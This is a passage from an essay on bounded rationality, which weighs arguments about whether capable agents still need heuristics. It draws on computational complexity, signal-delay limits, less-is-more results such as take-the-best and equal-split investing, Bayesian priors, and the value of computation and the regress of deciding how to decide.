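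Sampling helps if the test has few possible results. The regulator can simulate the process many times for a safe drug and many times for a dangerous one, count how often each result appears, and take the action that did better in the simulations that matched her actual result. With enough simulations, this method very probably comes close to the best achievable average. The number of simulations she needs grows in proportion to the number of possible results, and cutting the permitted shortfall from 10% to 1% requires 100 times as many simulations. Liu presents this as a justification for learning from samples.

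These theorems apply to every method that runs in polynomial time, including shortcuts, so a rule of thumb can't give the regulator a better guarantee than a careful calculation that stops in time. The results show that full Bayesian reasoning sometimes takes too much computation, but they give no reason to think that a shortcut does well in the same cases.

### How often do hard cases arise?

The strongest objection to applying these results to real agents is that they describe worst cases. Complexity theorists measure a method by the longest time it takes on any input of a given size, so a problem can be NP-hard even if an agent rarely or never meets a hard case of it. Liu accepts this, and adds that a method whose running time grows exponentially may still be fast on small problems. Checking 30 beliefs by brute force means testing about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer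 can do quickly.

Larger problems may have structure that makes them easy. Checking consistency is tractable if each statement links at most two basic facts, such as "if the bakery is open, it has bread". Dagum and Luby found in 1997 that approximate inference in a Bayesian network is tractable if its probabilities are not too extreme. Suppose a cough has a probability of 0.2 under one combination of causes and 0.6 under another, a ratio of three to one. Their method runs in polynomial time if the largest such ratio in the network doesn't grow too fast with the network's size. In Cooper's encoding, the probability that a step holds jumps from 0 to 1, so the ratio has no bound. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are almost completely determined by others.

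This objection shows that NP-hardness alone doesn't establish a need for shortcuts in everyday life. It is weaker against Tyre's guess, which requires only that, at each level of capacity, some of the problems a capable agent would actually face are hard.

Other agents could create hard problems on purpose. Well-known encryption systems rely on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and their designers can use longer numbers as computers improve. Liu also suggests that a firm might make its disclosures hard to interpret, though he leaves the question of when this would work to future research. Encryption is a weak example in favor of shortcuts, however, because an agent that can't calculate the factors of a 400-digit number won't find them by instinct either. The sensible response is not to try to break the code.

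### Which problem does the shortcut solve?

*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that when people can't calculate an exact answer, it is a mistake to say that they reach it roughly, by heuristic, because a heuristic solves a different problem and gives a different answer for some inputs. A psychologist who says that people compute the exact answer by heuristic therefore makes two incompatible predictions about those inputs.

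Unless P = NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only a finite number, a computer could store the right answers to those in a table and use the heuristic for everything else, which would be a fast, exact method for the problem. The heuristic could still be right nearly always, since infinitely many errors can be rare among all inputs.

The heuristic's answers can't always be close to the exact one either, at least if "close" means differing in no more than a fixed number of places. Suppose someone wants to mark each of 140 claims true or false to satisfy as many conditions as possible, and a fast method always gets at most two marks wrong. A computer could then again solve the hard problem exactly by trying every change to one mark or a pair of marks, 9,870 changes in all, and keeping the best result.

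This result is less of a problem for an agent than for a psychologist, because an agent usually cares about how good an answer is. A delivery route may share few roads with the shortest route and still be only 1% longer, so the driver uses only 1% more fuel.

Looking for a "good enough" answer doesn't automatically make a problem tractable, as van Rooij and colleagues also stress. In general, finding an arrangement that satisfies a chosen number of conditions is intractable, just like finding the arrangement that satisfies the most. Simon's house seller had an easy task because offers came to him and he only had to compare each one with $15,000. If he had to construct an acceptable offer from thousands of interacting terms, his low standard might save him little work.

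Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the account of what people are trying to do, then proving that the new problem is tractable. They give the example of Cherniak, who stopped requiring complete consistency and required only that a rational agent would sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs. This requirement may be too weak, since someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

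A further difficulty is that something has to find the instincts. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that appeals to evolution, such as Lieder and Griffiths's, only move the intractability from thinking to evolution. Natural selection would have to search through possible rules with limited time and limited populations.

A narrower argument for shortcuts still holds. If P ≠ NP, no fixed increase in speed makes every large consistency check feasible, and each extra belief in a brute-force check doubles the stake needed to justify the check. An agent that faces ever larger problems without helpful structure will at some size do better to skip part of the reasoning, provided an easier problem is worth solving instead. The pairwise test solves such an easier problem, and it is useful if direct contradictions cause most of the trouble.

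But skipping part of the reasoning is very different from acting on instinct. Pollock thought an agent should adopt a good enough plan and keep looking for small improvements. That agent uses a heuristic, because it ignores almost all of the 10⁹⁰ possible plans for its week, but it still predicts what would happen if it went to the bank first. The complexity results are therefore strong evidence against exhaustive reasoning but very little evidence against partial reasoning from a model.

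### When the answer has too far to travel

Signals take time to travel, so a central decision can arrive too late however fast the central processor is. When someone's ankle starts to turn, a reflex through the spinal cord can tighten the muscles before the brain responds. Suppose nerve signals travel at 50 metres a second, the relevant part of the spinal cord is one metre from the ankle, and the brain is half a metre further on. The round trip then takes 40 milliseconds through the spinal cord and 60 through the brain. Even a brain that decided instantly would respond 20 milliseconds later than the reflex. A faster brain could shorten only the processing time, which comes on top of that delay.

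Much larger minds would face longer delays. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) reviewed the physical limits on very powerful computers, which he called "Jupiter brains", and stressed that these limits hold regardless of what an intelligent being wants or what technology it has. One limit is the speed of light, *c*. A signal needs at least 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross a sphere of radius *R*, and *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average time between two random points inside it as 36*R*/35*c*. Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 kilometres, so a signal would take 0.47 seconds to cross a computer of that size and 0.24 seconds for an average trip within it.

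How much the delay matters depends on how much each part of the system can do while it waits. In the human brain, signals take up to 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a neuron could fire about ten times during the longest delay. If the parts of a Jupiter-sized computer performed a billion steps a second, each could complete 470 million steps while a signal crossed from one side to the other. Faster parts would complete even more steps in that time, so communicating with the centre would take more steps.

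Ordinary machines face the same limit. A robot 3,000 kilometres from the data centre that controls it must wait at least 20 milliseconds for an answer. If it has to correct a slip within 10 milliseconds, it must do so by itself, however powerful the data centre is.

The robot may still have time to reason about its response. In ten milliseconds, an on-board processor that performs a billion steps a second can complete ten million, which may be enough to model the slip and compare several ways of recovering. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed. Local processors could therefore do much more reasoning in the same ten milliseconds, but a signal to the data centre can never travel faster than light.

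Information stored only in the data centre can't reach the robot in time, so the robot's response is a heuristic in the limited sense that it ignores that information. The data centre can reduce even that loss by preparing responses in advance. If ice is likely, it can calculate how the robot should recover from each kind of slip and send the instructions before the robot sets out. The robot would then react as quickly as an animal with a reflex, but its reaction would be a compiled shortcut that the data centre could replace when the weather changed.

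## Can a shortcut be more accurate even when thinking is free?

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information and computation, and that this would remain true "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". They call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that beyond some point more information or computation makes answers less accurate. They don't claim that less is always better, since a rule can also ignore too much.

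### Deciding on one good reason

Their main example is take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The task was to say which of two cities had more people, using nine yes-or-no facts about each city, called cues. A cue's validity is how often the city with that cue is larger, among pairs where only one city has it. For example, when only one city had a soccer team in the top league, that city was larger 87% of the time.

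Someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. Someone who has heard of both looks up the most valid cue. If only one city has it, the person picks that city and stops. Otherwise the person tries the next most valid cue, and guesses if none of the nine separates the cities. The search for Hamburg and Cologne goes as follows.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
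| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |

Take-the-best stops searching at the fifth cue and correctly picks Hamburg, which had 1.65 million people to Cologne's 0.95 million. It ignores the other four cues, including one that favours Cologne (a one-letter licence plate code, which large cities tend to have). Someone who counted cues would have found five for each city and had to guess. But take-the-best wrongly picks Dortmund over Essen because of Dortmund's soccer team, although Essen had about 28,000 more people.

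### The contests with regression

Shortcuts are usually compared with multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, allows for overlap between cues, and picks the weights that best fit the known cases. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%, averaged across simulated people who knew different amounts about the cities. Take-the-best looked up less than a third of the available information. However, the regression weights were fitted to the populations of the same 83 cities, and take-the-best started with the correct order of cues, so the contest did not show how well either method predicts new cases.

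In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested prediction methods on 20 data sets, including data on house prices, the sleep of mammals and drop-out rates at Chicago high schools. They fitted each method to part of a data set and tested its judgments on pairs from the rest. The methods included tallying, which chooses whichever option has more cues in its favour.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
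|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but was the least accurate at predicting the new ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression, and that none had guessed it would do better.

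The result depends on how much data the methods learn from. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, which describe 22 houses by ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better when both methods learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression did when they learned from 100. The contests also reduced measurements such as living space to "above the median" or "below the median", which removed detail that regression could have used.

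Regression is not an especially strong comparison, so Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, tested take-the-best against six other methods on the German cities, including a simple neural network and a support vector machine. They split the cities at random 5,000 times for each sample size, and take-the-best predicted more accurately than the other methods at nearly all sizes. This is better evidence for the heuristic, but Germany had only 83 such cities, so none of the methods could learn from thousands of examples.

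### Why a closer fit can predict worse

A method's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a forecaster uses the same method on many samples from the same source. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the truth. Variance is how much the forecasts differ from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

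Suppose a baker has two shops that sell an average of 100 and 104 loaves a week, though she doesn't know these figures. Weekly sales at each shop have a standard deviation of 10. To forecast next week's sales, she could use each shop's own past average. This method has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of weeks of records. Or she could take a shortcut, ignoring which shop each sale came from and using the joint average for both. Its forecast for each shop is off by two loaves on average, so its squared bias is 4, but it has half the variance because it uses twice as many records.

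| Method | Weeks of records | Bias² | Variance | Total before noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint average | 5 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Separate averages | 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint average | 50 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With five weeks of records, the joint average is more accurate, even though it treats two different shops as identical. Separate averages become more accurate from the thirteenth week. (Noise adds 100 to every total, so the difference is small compared with the ordinary variation in sales.)

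A method can therefore predict more accurately with an assumption known to be false. Gigerenzer and Brighton generated temperatures from a cubic curve, added noise, and fitted other curves to samples of 30 observations. Quadratic curves predicted better than tenth-degree curves, even though only the tenth-degree curves can match a cubic. The tenth-degree curves fitted the noise, as the baker's fifth-degree curve did when it forecast 250 loaves.

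The same explanation works for take-the-best, although not simply because it has fewer adjustable parts. Brighton and Gigerenzer compared it with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity over all the pairs it separates, while the greedy version considers only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues and provably fits the known cases better. But the later rankings rest on fewer and fewer pairs, so they change more from one sample to the next, and the greedy version predicted city sizes less accurately.

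Take-the-best ignores the overlap between the cues about cities, which is real, but it still won because the greedy version could not estimate that overlap reliably from so few cases. Ignoring overlap doesn't always help. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still lost to the greedy version, because take-the-best had higher variance.

Tallying has similar limits. Early research found that it did well when the cues were correlated, when they could predict at most half of the variation in the outcome, and when there were no more than ten cases per cue (100 cases for ten cues).

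### Effects with other causes

Some less-is-more effects arise for reasons other than variance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people picking the larger of two German cities, knowing only which names they had heard before. When a person recognised just one of the two, the recognised city was larger 80% of the time. Someone who recognised half the cities could use this clue for about half the pairs and guess the rest, getting 65% right. Someone who recognised every city had to guess every time and got 50%.

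The second person does worse because "I have heard of it" no longer helps tell the cities apart. An agent that also remembered how often it had come across each name could recognise them all and still have most of the information it needs to guess well. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, regards recognition as a good way to guess when nothing better is available. He notes that two later studies failed to replicate a well-known finding that people could beat professional investors by choosing companies they recognised.

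In other cases the extra thinking itself seems to do harm. Expert golfers putt better when they have only three seconds, and some AI systems give worse answers after reasoning for longer. These cases show that an agent can use extra time badly, but not that the best use of that time wouldn't help.

### Splitting money equally

Investors face a particularly severe shortage of data. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk. An investor who uses his method must estimate the average return of each asset, how much it varies, and how it moves with every other asset, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets. The 1/*N* rule needs none of these estimates, because it puts an equal share of the money into each of *N* assets. Markowitz used this rule for his own retirement savings.

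*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the 1/*N* rule with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Every month, each method chose a new portfolio using the previous ten years of data. Of the 15 methods, 1/*N* came first on certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It came second on turnover, the amount of buying and selling required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. Some methods beat it on one measure, but none did so consistently.

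DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the optimising methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Even if such records existed, the companies and the economy would have changed so much in that time that most of the data would be of little use for next month's decision. A faster computer can find the optimal portfolio for a given set of estimates sooner, but it can't provide the long record of stable returns needed to make those estimates accurate.

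The rule's success doesn't show that investors should ignore what they know. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse investor with no information to distinguish between the assets should also split her money equally. The optimising methods did worse because they treated chance differences in ten years of returns as real differences between the assets.

### Can free information do harm?

These results seem to conflict with Good's Principle, the rule that a rational agent never turns down free information. I. J. Good proved it in 1967 for an ideal Bayesian. Suppose an agent can choose an act *a* now, or can first observe some evidence *e* at no cost. By its own probabilities, its expected utility satisfies

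Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*).

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks first and then takes the best act for whatever it sees, and the right side is its expected utility if it acts now. Looking can't lower expected utility, because whatever the agent sees, it can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. Looking raises expected utility if some possible observation would lead the agent to a better act.

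Suppose a baker thinks there is a 60% chance of a fair tomorrow. Baking extra loaves will gain her $100 if there is a fair and lose her $100 if there isn't, so baking is worth $20 on average. A neighbour offers a free tip, and she thinks his tips are right 80% of the time. If she bakes only when he says there will be a fair, she expects a 48% chance of gaining $100 and an 8% chance of losing $100, so following his tip is worth $40 on average.

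But the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the neighbour is actually right only 30% of the time, following his tips loses her $10 on average, and she would have done better to ignore him and bake. This doesn't contradict Good, because she still expected to gain by listening. His theorem shows that refusing free evidence is irrational given the agent's own probabilities, but not that using the evidence will make the agent more accurate.

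The contests don't refute the theorem either. Ordinary regression uses only the sample, not prior knowledge such as the fact that enormous weights are unlikely. An ideal Bayesian would use that knowledge, and so would react less to chance patterns in a small sample.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues expressed this reply mathematically. Their first model sets the cues' weights using a prior, which is a set of probabilities representing what the agent believes before it sees the data. Under this prior, each weight has a known direction (for example, having a soccer team makes a city more likely to be large) and is probably small. How small depends on the strength of the prior.

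With a very weak prior, the data determine the weights almost entirely, and the model becomes a form of regression. As the prior gets stronger, the data change the weights less. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the data have no effect and every weight shrinks towards zero at the same rate. The weights also become equal, and a comparison using equal weights gives the same answer whether each weight is 0.001 or 1. The model then counts the cues that favour each option, a method called tallying.

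Their second model does the same for take-the-best, using a prior on the overlap between cues. Without the prior, the model reproduces ordinary regression. An infinitely strong prior removes overlap from the calculation entirely, and deciding by the strongest cue then gives the same choices as take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the earlier contests. In every one, a version with a prior of intermediate strength was the most accurate, beating both the heuristic and regression. They conclude that heuristics do well because heuristics approximate sensible priors, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. They also found that regression beat tallying once both methods were given the direction of each cue. Part of tallying's usual advantage therefore comes from regression getting some directions wrong in small samples.

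The baker can find a similar compromise. Suppose she knows that shops like hers typically sell about two loaves more or less than the average for the pair. With five weeks of records, her best forecast for a shop starts at the joint average and moves 29% of the way towards the shop's own average. Its error before noise is 12.9, compared with 14 for the joint average and 20 for separate averages. With 50 weeks of records, the best forecast moves 80% of the way, and its error is 1.8, compared with 5 for the joint average and 2 for separate averages.

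This is a strong objection to the general accuracy claim, because the heuristics beat regression but lost to a careful method with a better prior. However, Parpart and colleagues identified that prior, which was of intermediate strength, by measuring accuracy on new cases across a range of priors. An agent has to choose the strength of its prior before it knows how the new cases will turn out.

### When no prior can be trusted

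An agent can't always find a good prior. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe the difficulty using a "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two forecasting methods are equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. One method does better than another only if its assumptions suit the problem. This applies to Bayesian methods too, and some of the optimisers that failed to beat equal shares consistently in DeMiguel and colleagues' study were Bayesian.

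Suppose the baker wrongly expects her shops to differ from their joint average by about ten loaves, when they actually differ by about two. With five weeks of records, she will move her forecast 91% of the way from the joint average to each shop's own average. Her careful forecast will then have an error of 18.3, compared with 14 if she had simply used the joint average.

Shortcuts can also contain useful knowledge that nobody has written down as a prior. Experienced retail managers often treat a customer as inactive after a fixed period without a purchase, such as nine months. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared this kind of rule with a sophisticated statistical model trained on 40 weeks of purchases. The managers' rule classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, and the model 75%. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for a music seller the methods tied at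 77%. The managers had based the cutoff on experience that the model did not have.

But the no-free-lunch theorem applies to heuristics too, and Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that heuristics work only in suitable environments. If the two shops each really differ from their joint average by ten loaves, the joint average has an error of 110 after five weeks, while separate averages still have an error of 20. A baker who wrongly expected a difference of two, and so moved only 29% of the way from the joint average to the separate ones, would have an error of 62, which is worse than using separate averages but much better than assuming no difference at all.

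An agent without a trustworthy prior has to choose between methods that may all be wrong, and the simplest can be the most wrong, so lacking such a prior isn't enough reason to prefer the shortcut. Gigerenzer and Brighton's case is strongest when a shortcut has already done well on similar problems and the agent has too little data to improve on it.

### What would more computing power change?

Karlan suggests that take-the-best is accurate because it keeps limited reasoners from being overwhelmed or confused by information. He argues that people have to choose between a heuristic and an ideal rule carried out badly, and that an ideal reasoner could perhaps manage with ideal rules alone. If so, the advantage of shortcuts would shrink as capacity grew. That may well be true of people who reason in their heads, but it can't explain the contests, because computers ran the regressions and had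 no trouble handling the information. Regression lost because it had too few cases to learn from.

Computing power alone therefore doesn't remove the advantage that shortcuts have over methods that overfit, but it can help indirectly. Parpart and colleagues allow that the intermediate methods may take too much computation for a brain, in which case people use heuristics as a less demanding approximation. A more powerful agent could run those methods and test many priors against its data. For such an agent, the shortcut's remaining advantage would be that it takes less computation.

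More data helps if it is relevant. The baker could wait for the thirteenth week, or a chain with 500 shops could measure how much its shops usually differ and use that as a prior for a new shop. Capable agents will often have such broad experience, which should make crude shortcuts less useful to them. But Brighton and Gigerenzer warn against assuming that large samples make variance unimportant. In a competition to predict who would buy insurance, the differences between entries came overwhelmingly from variance, and the best entry used a simple method that assumes the cues are independent.

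In an unstable world, relevant data may stay scarce however long an agent collects it. If the baker's neighbourhoods change so quickly that only the last five weeks help predict the next one, the joint average will remain more accurate than separate averages. A well-chosen compromise will still be slightly more accurate than both, but its advantage over the joint average almost disappears when there is very little data. With a single week of records, the best compromise moves only 7% of the way from the joint average towards each shop's own average, and its error is 53.7, compared with 54 for the joint average and 100 for separate averages. The compromise is the better choice if thinking is free, but the joint average is better if finding the compromise takes even a little effort.

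## Could a capable agent choose the right amount of thought for each problem?

To decide whether to look for a better forecast, the baker has to judge beforehand how much the search would help. An agent that always judged this correctly would use a crude rule where one was good enough and think longer where it was worthwhile. This was the last of Tyre's three suggestions, and it would mean that instinct and reasoning were no longer separate mechanisms.

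### What is one more step of thought worth?

The value of a computation is the expected gain from the better action it may lead to, minus its cost. For a single step that costs *c*,

value = average expected utility of the best action after the step − expected utility of the best action now − *c*.

This is Good's comparison for free information with *c* subtracted, so the value can be negative. A step that can't change the agent's choice is worth −*c*, however interesting its result. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to Matheson and Good, who proposed it independently in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of how to control a sequence of computations, and used it in a program that played the board game Othello.

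Hay and colleagues analysed a model in which the calculation is easy. Suppose a dispatcher earns $12 for each parcel that arrives on time. A parcel sent by the usual route has a 50% chance of arriving on time. The new route's on-time rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so its expected rate is also 50%. A computer can simulate a trip on the new route, and simulated trips are on time as often as real ones would be.

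If the simulated trip is on time, the new route's expected on-time rate rises to two-thirds, so taking it is worth $8. If the trip is late, the expected rate falls to one-third, and the dispatcher should take the usual route, worth $6. The two results are equally likely, so with the simulation she can expect $7 instead of $6. The simulation is therefore worth running if it costs less than $1.

Now suppose each simulation costs 10 cents and the dispatcher has run one. A second can't improve her choice by itself, because at most it would make the new route look as good as the usual one. If she looked only one step ahead, she would stop, but a second and third simulation together could change her mind. Her best policy is to continue until one kind of result leads by two, or until she has run five simulations. With this policy she runs 2.8 simulations on average and earns 98 cents more per parcel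 than by deciding at once, compared with 90 cents more if she stops after one.

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step method, which they call myopic, never continues computing when the best policy would stop. However, it often stops too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and has the agent stop when no computation has a positive value.

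The dispatcher should decide at once if each simulation costs more than $1. At 10 cents she should run up to five, and at a hundredth of a cent she should often run many more. In this small problem, the same calculation leads to both snap decisions and long deliberation, just as Tyre imagined.

The right amount of thought can even cost more than the decision is worth. Suppose the dispatcher knows that the new route is on time either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability, and that learning which would be worth $1. At 10 cents per simulation, she should again continue until one kind of result leads by two. Each pair of simulations has a four-in-nine chance of leaving the results level. (Hay and colleagues give one in three, which doesn't match their own success rates.) About 2% of the time, she will have spent $1 on ten simulations and the results will still be level.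 The next simulation will still be worth running, because the money already spent no longer matters.

### Planning the thinking can take longer than doing it

Finding the dispatcher's best policy also takes computation. She can find it by working backwards through every possible tally of on-time and late results. Hay and colleagues proved a limit on how many simulations the best policy ever uses. When each simulation costs 10 cents, the limit is 27, so she has to consider about 400 tallies. On a computer 1,000 times faster, a simulation might cost a hundredth of a cent, which would raise the limit to about 30,000. The number of tallies grows roughly with the square of the limit, so she would then have to consider about 450 million.

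A tally may take much less work than a simulation, so planning could still be worthwhile here. But this problem has only one uncertain option. With several, the agent can't give each computation a fixed score and run the one with the highest. Another of Hay and colleagues' examples, put in dollars, shows why. A builder is choosing between two jobs. Job A is equally likely to earn or lose her $1,500, and job B is equally likely to earn her $250 or $1,750. Working through the plans for either job costs $200 and reveals its exact value. She should start with job A, which improves her expected result by $50, compared with $12.50 if she starts with job B. If someone then offers her a third job that will certainly earn $1,000, she should start with job B, for an improvement of $200 compared with $137.50 for job A. The third job changes which plans she should work through first, even though jobs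 A and B are the same as before, so she has to consider all the jobs together.

Russell and Subramanian found that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They add that I. J. Good's procedure for controlling search in chess was fairly simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

### Deciding how to decide how to decide

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad describes the difficulty as a regress. He considers someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Her basic problem, D0, is to choose an amount. Thinking takes effort, so she also faces D1, which includes choosing a method for deciding. Choosing a method takes effort too, which leads to D2, and so on without end. If she had to settle every level before acting, she would never save anything.

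Some theorists have tried to find the limit that these problems approach. According to Thorstad, the proofs typically need uncountably many levels, and one proof gives a solution only for a procedure that recommends the same action whatever the world is like. He reasonably doubts that such problems have much to do with the ones limited agents face.

Each move up a level usually gains less than the one before. In the dispatcher's case, simulating once instead of guessing gains 90 cents, and replacing the one-step rule with the best policy adds 8 cents. Thinking about how to find that policy can't add more than those 8 cents. If finding it would cost more than 8 cents per parcel, she should keep the one-step rule. But she can be sure of these figures only after somebody has worked out the best policy, so an agent facing a new problem has to stop thinking without knowing exactly how much more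 it could gain.

### What stops the regress?

The simplest way to decide when to stop is to follow a fixed rule, such as looking one step ahead. If a designer built the rule in, it is an instinct. Such a rule may not suit a faster machine. When each simulation costs a hundredth of a cent, the one-step rule still stops after one simulation and gains the dispatcher $1, while running 100 simulations would gain her $1.48. The rule's shortfall has grown from 8 cents to about 48 cents, so greater capacity has made this instinct worse relative to what the machine could do.

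A rule for allocating thought can also fit poorly because it was designed for a different problem. Go programs of the time chose which moves to simulate using a method derived from research on slot machines. A gambler loses money on a bad machine and so should soon avoid it, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The slot-machine method therefore neglects moves that look poor at first, and it has no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues' replacements did better in Go and in one-off decisions, although they were also heuristics.

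The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should decide at some level to stop deliberating and satisfice, meaning settle for an action that is good enough. Thorstad replies that satisficing needs a standard, an order of search and a way to adjust the standard, and an agent can deliberate about all of these. There is also no guarantee that an action chosen without further thought will be good enough. Thorstad agrees that agents must act without higher-level deliberation at some point, but thinks Elster assumes this instead of explaining it.

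An agent could instead learn to estimate when thinking is worth the time. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) describes a model in which people predict each strategy's reward and running time from a few features of the problem, then pick the strategy with the highest predicted reward after subtracting the value of the time it takes. The predictions are weighted sums of these features, with weights learned from experience. For example, a dispatcher might learn that a careful simulation gains about 5 cents per stop on a route and costs $1 in delay. She skips the simulation for a route with 8 stops, where she expects to gain 40 cents, and runs it for one with 25 stops, where she expects to gain $1.25. Her check takes one multiplication, so she has no reason to deliberate about whether to make it.

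People do seem to learn how much to think. In three experiments, Lieder and Griffiths found that people who began by thinking too little or too much learned to correct this, and that people learned to fit their strategies to the problem. Lieder gives a similar account of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to whatever number a person had in mind at the start. In his model, people adjust the number step by step and stop when the expected improvement no longer justifies the time another adjustment would take. Two experiments confirmed the prediction that the bias grows when the penalty for taking time is higher and shrinks when the penalty for errors is higher. In the model, the starting number has no influence after 250 adjustments, so a fast enough thinker would lose this bias.

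But the agent still makes this estimate without deliberating and without using most of what it knows. Unlike a fixed rule, the estimate corrects itself, but only after the agent has made mistakes. It may also be badly wrong about unfamiliar problems, where an agent most needs to know whether to think. Something built in still determines which features the agent notices and how it learns from them.

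Russell and Subramanian prefer to optimise the whole program in advance, so that no single decision has to justify its own deliberation. The machine then follows the program without asking whether it is a good one. This ends the regress for the machine but passes the problem to whoever does the optimising, and a designer with limited time also has to stop searching somewhere. (Rich and colleagues raised the same difficulty about evolution.)

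Optimising in advance can also produce new shortcuts. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) explains the usual method, in which an algorithm treats an agent's beliefs as positions in a game and its computations as moves, then looks for the best way to play. Lieder and his colleagues applied such an algorithm to choices between bets with payoffs of up to 25 cents, where looking at one payoff cost the equivalent of a cent. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was to look only at each bet's payoff for that outcome and take the first bet that offered about 16 cents or more. This strategy combines Simon's satisficing with take-the-best. People in such environments used it very often, but Lieder estimates that, across several environments, their use of their resources was at most 88% as good as it could have been.

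Each of these solutions relies on some unexamined procedure to control deliberation, so even a capable agent can't deliberate about everything. This only weakly supports Tyre's guess, because an agent that followed a rule for how long to think, such as "stop when another step isn't worth the effort", might still reason carefully about nearly everything it did.

### A sensible shortcut can lead to a bad choice

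Even if an agent always picked the right amount of thought, it would still make mistakes when it used shortcuts. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality. He imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference who takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. Her method is sensible because comparing every hotel would take too long. But she has chosen the worse room, and she would probably change her booking if someone pointed this out.

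The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking takes more effort than it is worth. Simon and most of his successors have avoided the paradox by calling an action rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this definition hides real errors. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They usually take longer and feel less sure than on versions where the quick answer is right, so they seem to be monitoring their thinking properly. Someone who overrode every quick answer would avoid the mistake but waste effort on many answers that were right. So accepting the quick answer may be a reasonable policy even though it is wrong in this case.

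Another response is to lower the standard and count any good-enough action as rational. Thorstad rejects this too, because it would allow a house seller to turn down a higher price she could have had without delay or risk.

His own solution is to judge actions and methods of deciding separately, by the same demanding standard. An action is rational only if no other action has higher expected utility, and a method is rational only if no other method does better once the effort of using it is included. On this view, the hotel guest used a rational method but made an irrational booking, and the two judgments don't contradict each other.

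Thorstad deals with the regress in the same way. Each level poses a separate problem, and the best solution at a high level may be to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. This removes the logical puzzle, since an agent no longer has to solve every level before any action can count as rational, but it doesn't explain how the agent can recognise the level at which to stop. Thorstad mentions an increasingly popular view that people rely on feelings that arise while they think, such as the sense that an answer is wrong. On that view, people use something very like an instinct to decide when to reason.

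Level separation also limits what Tyre's third suggestion could achieve. A perfect process for choosing how much to think would remove the conflict over which method to use, but the agent would still take some actions it would have rejected after more thought.

### When are a few ways of thinking enough?

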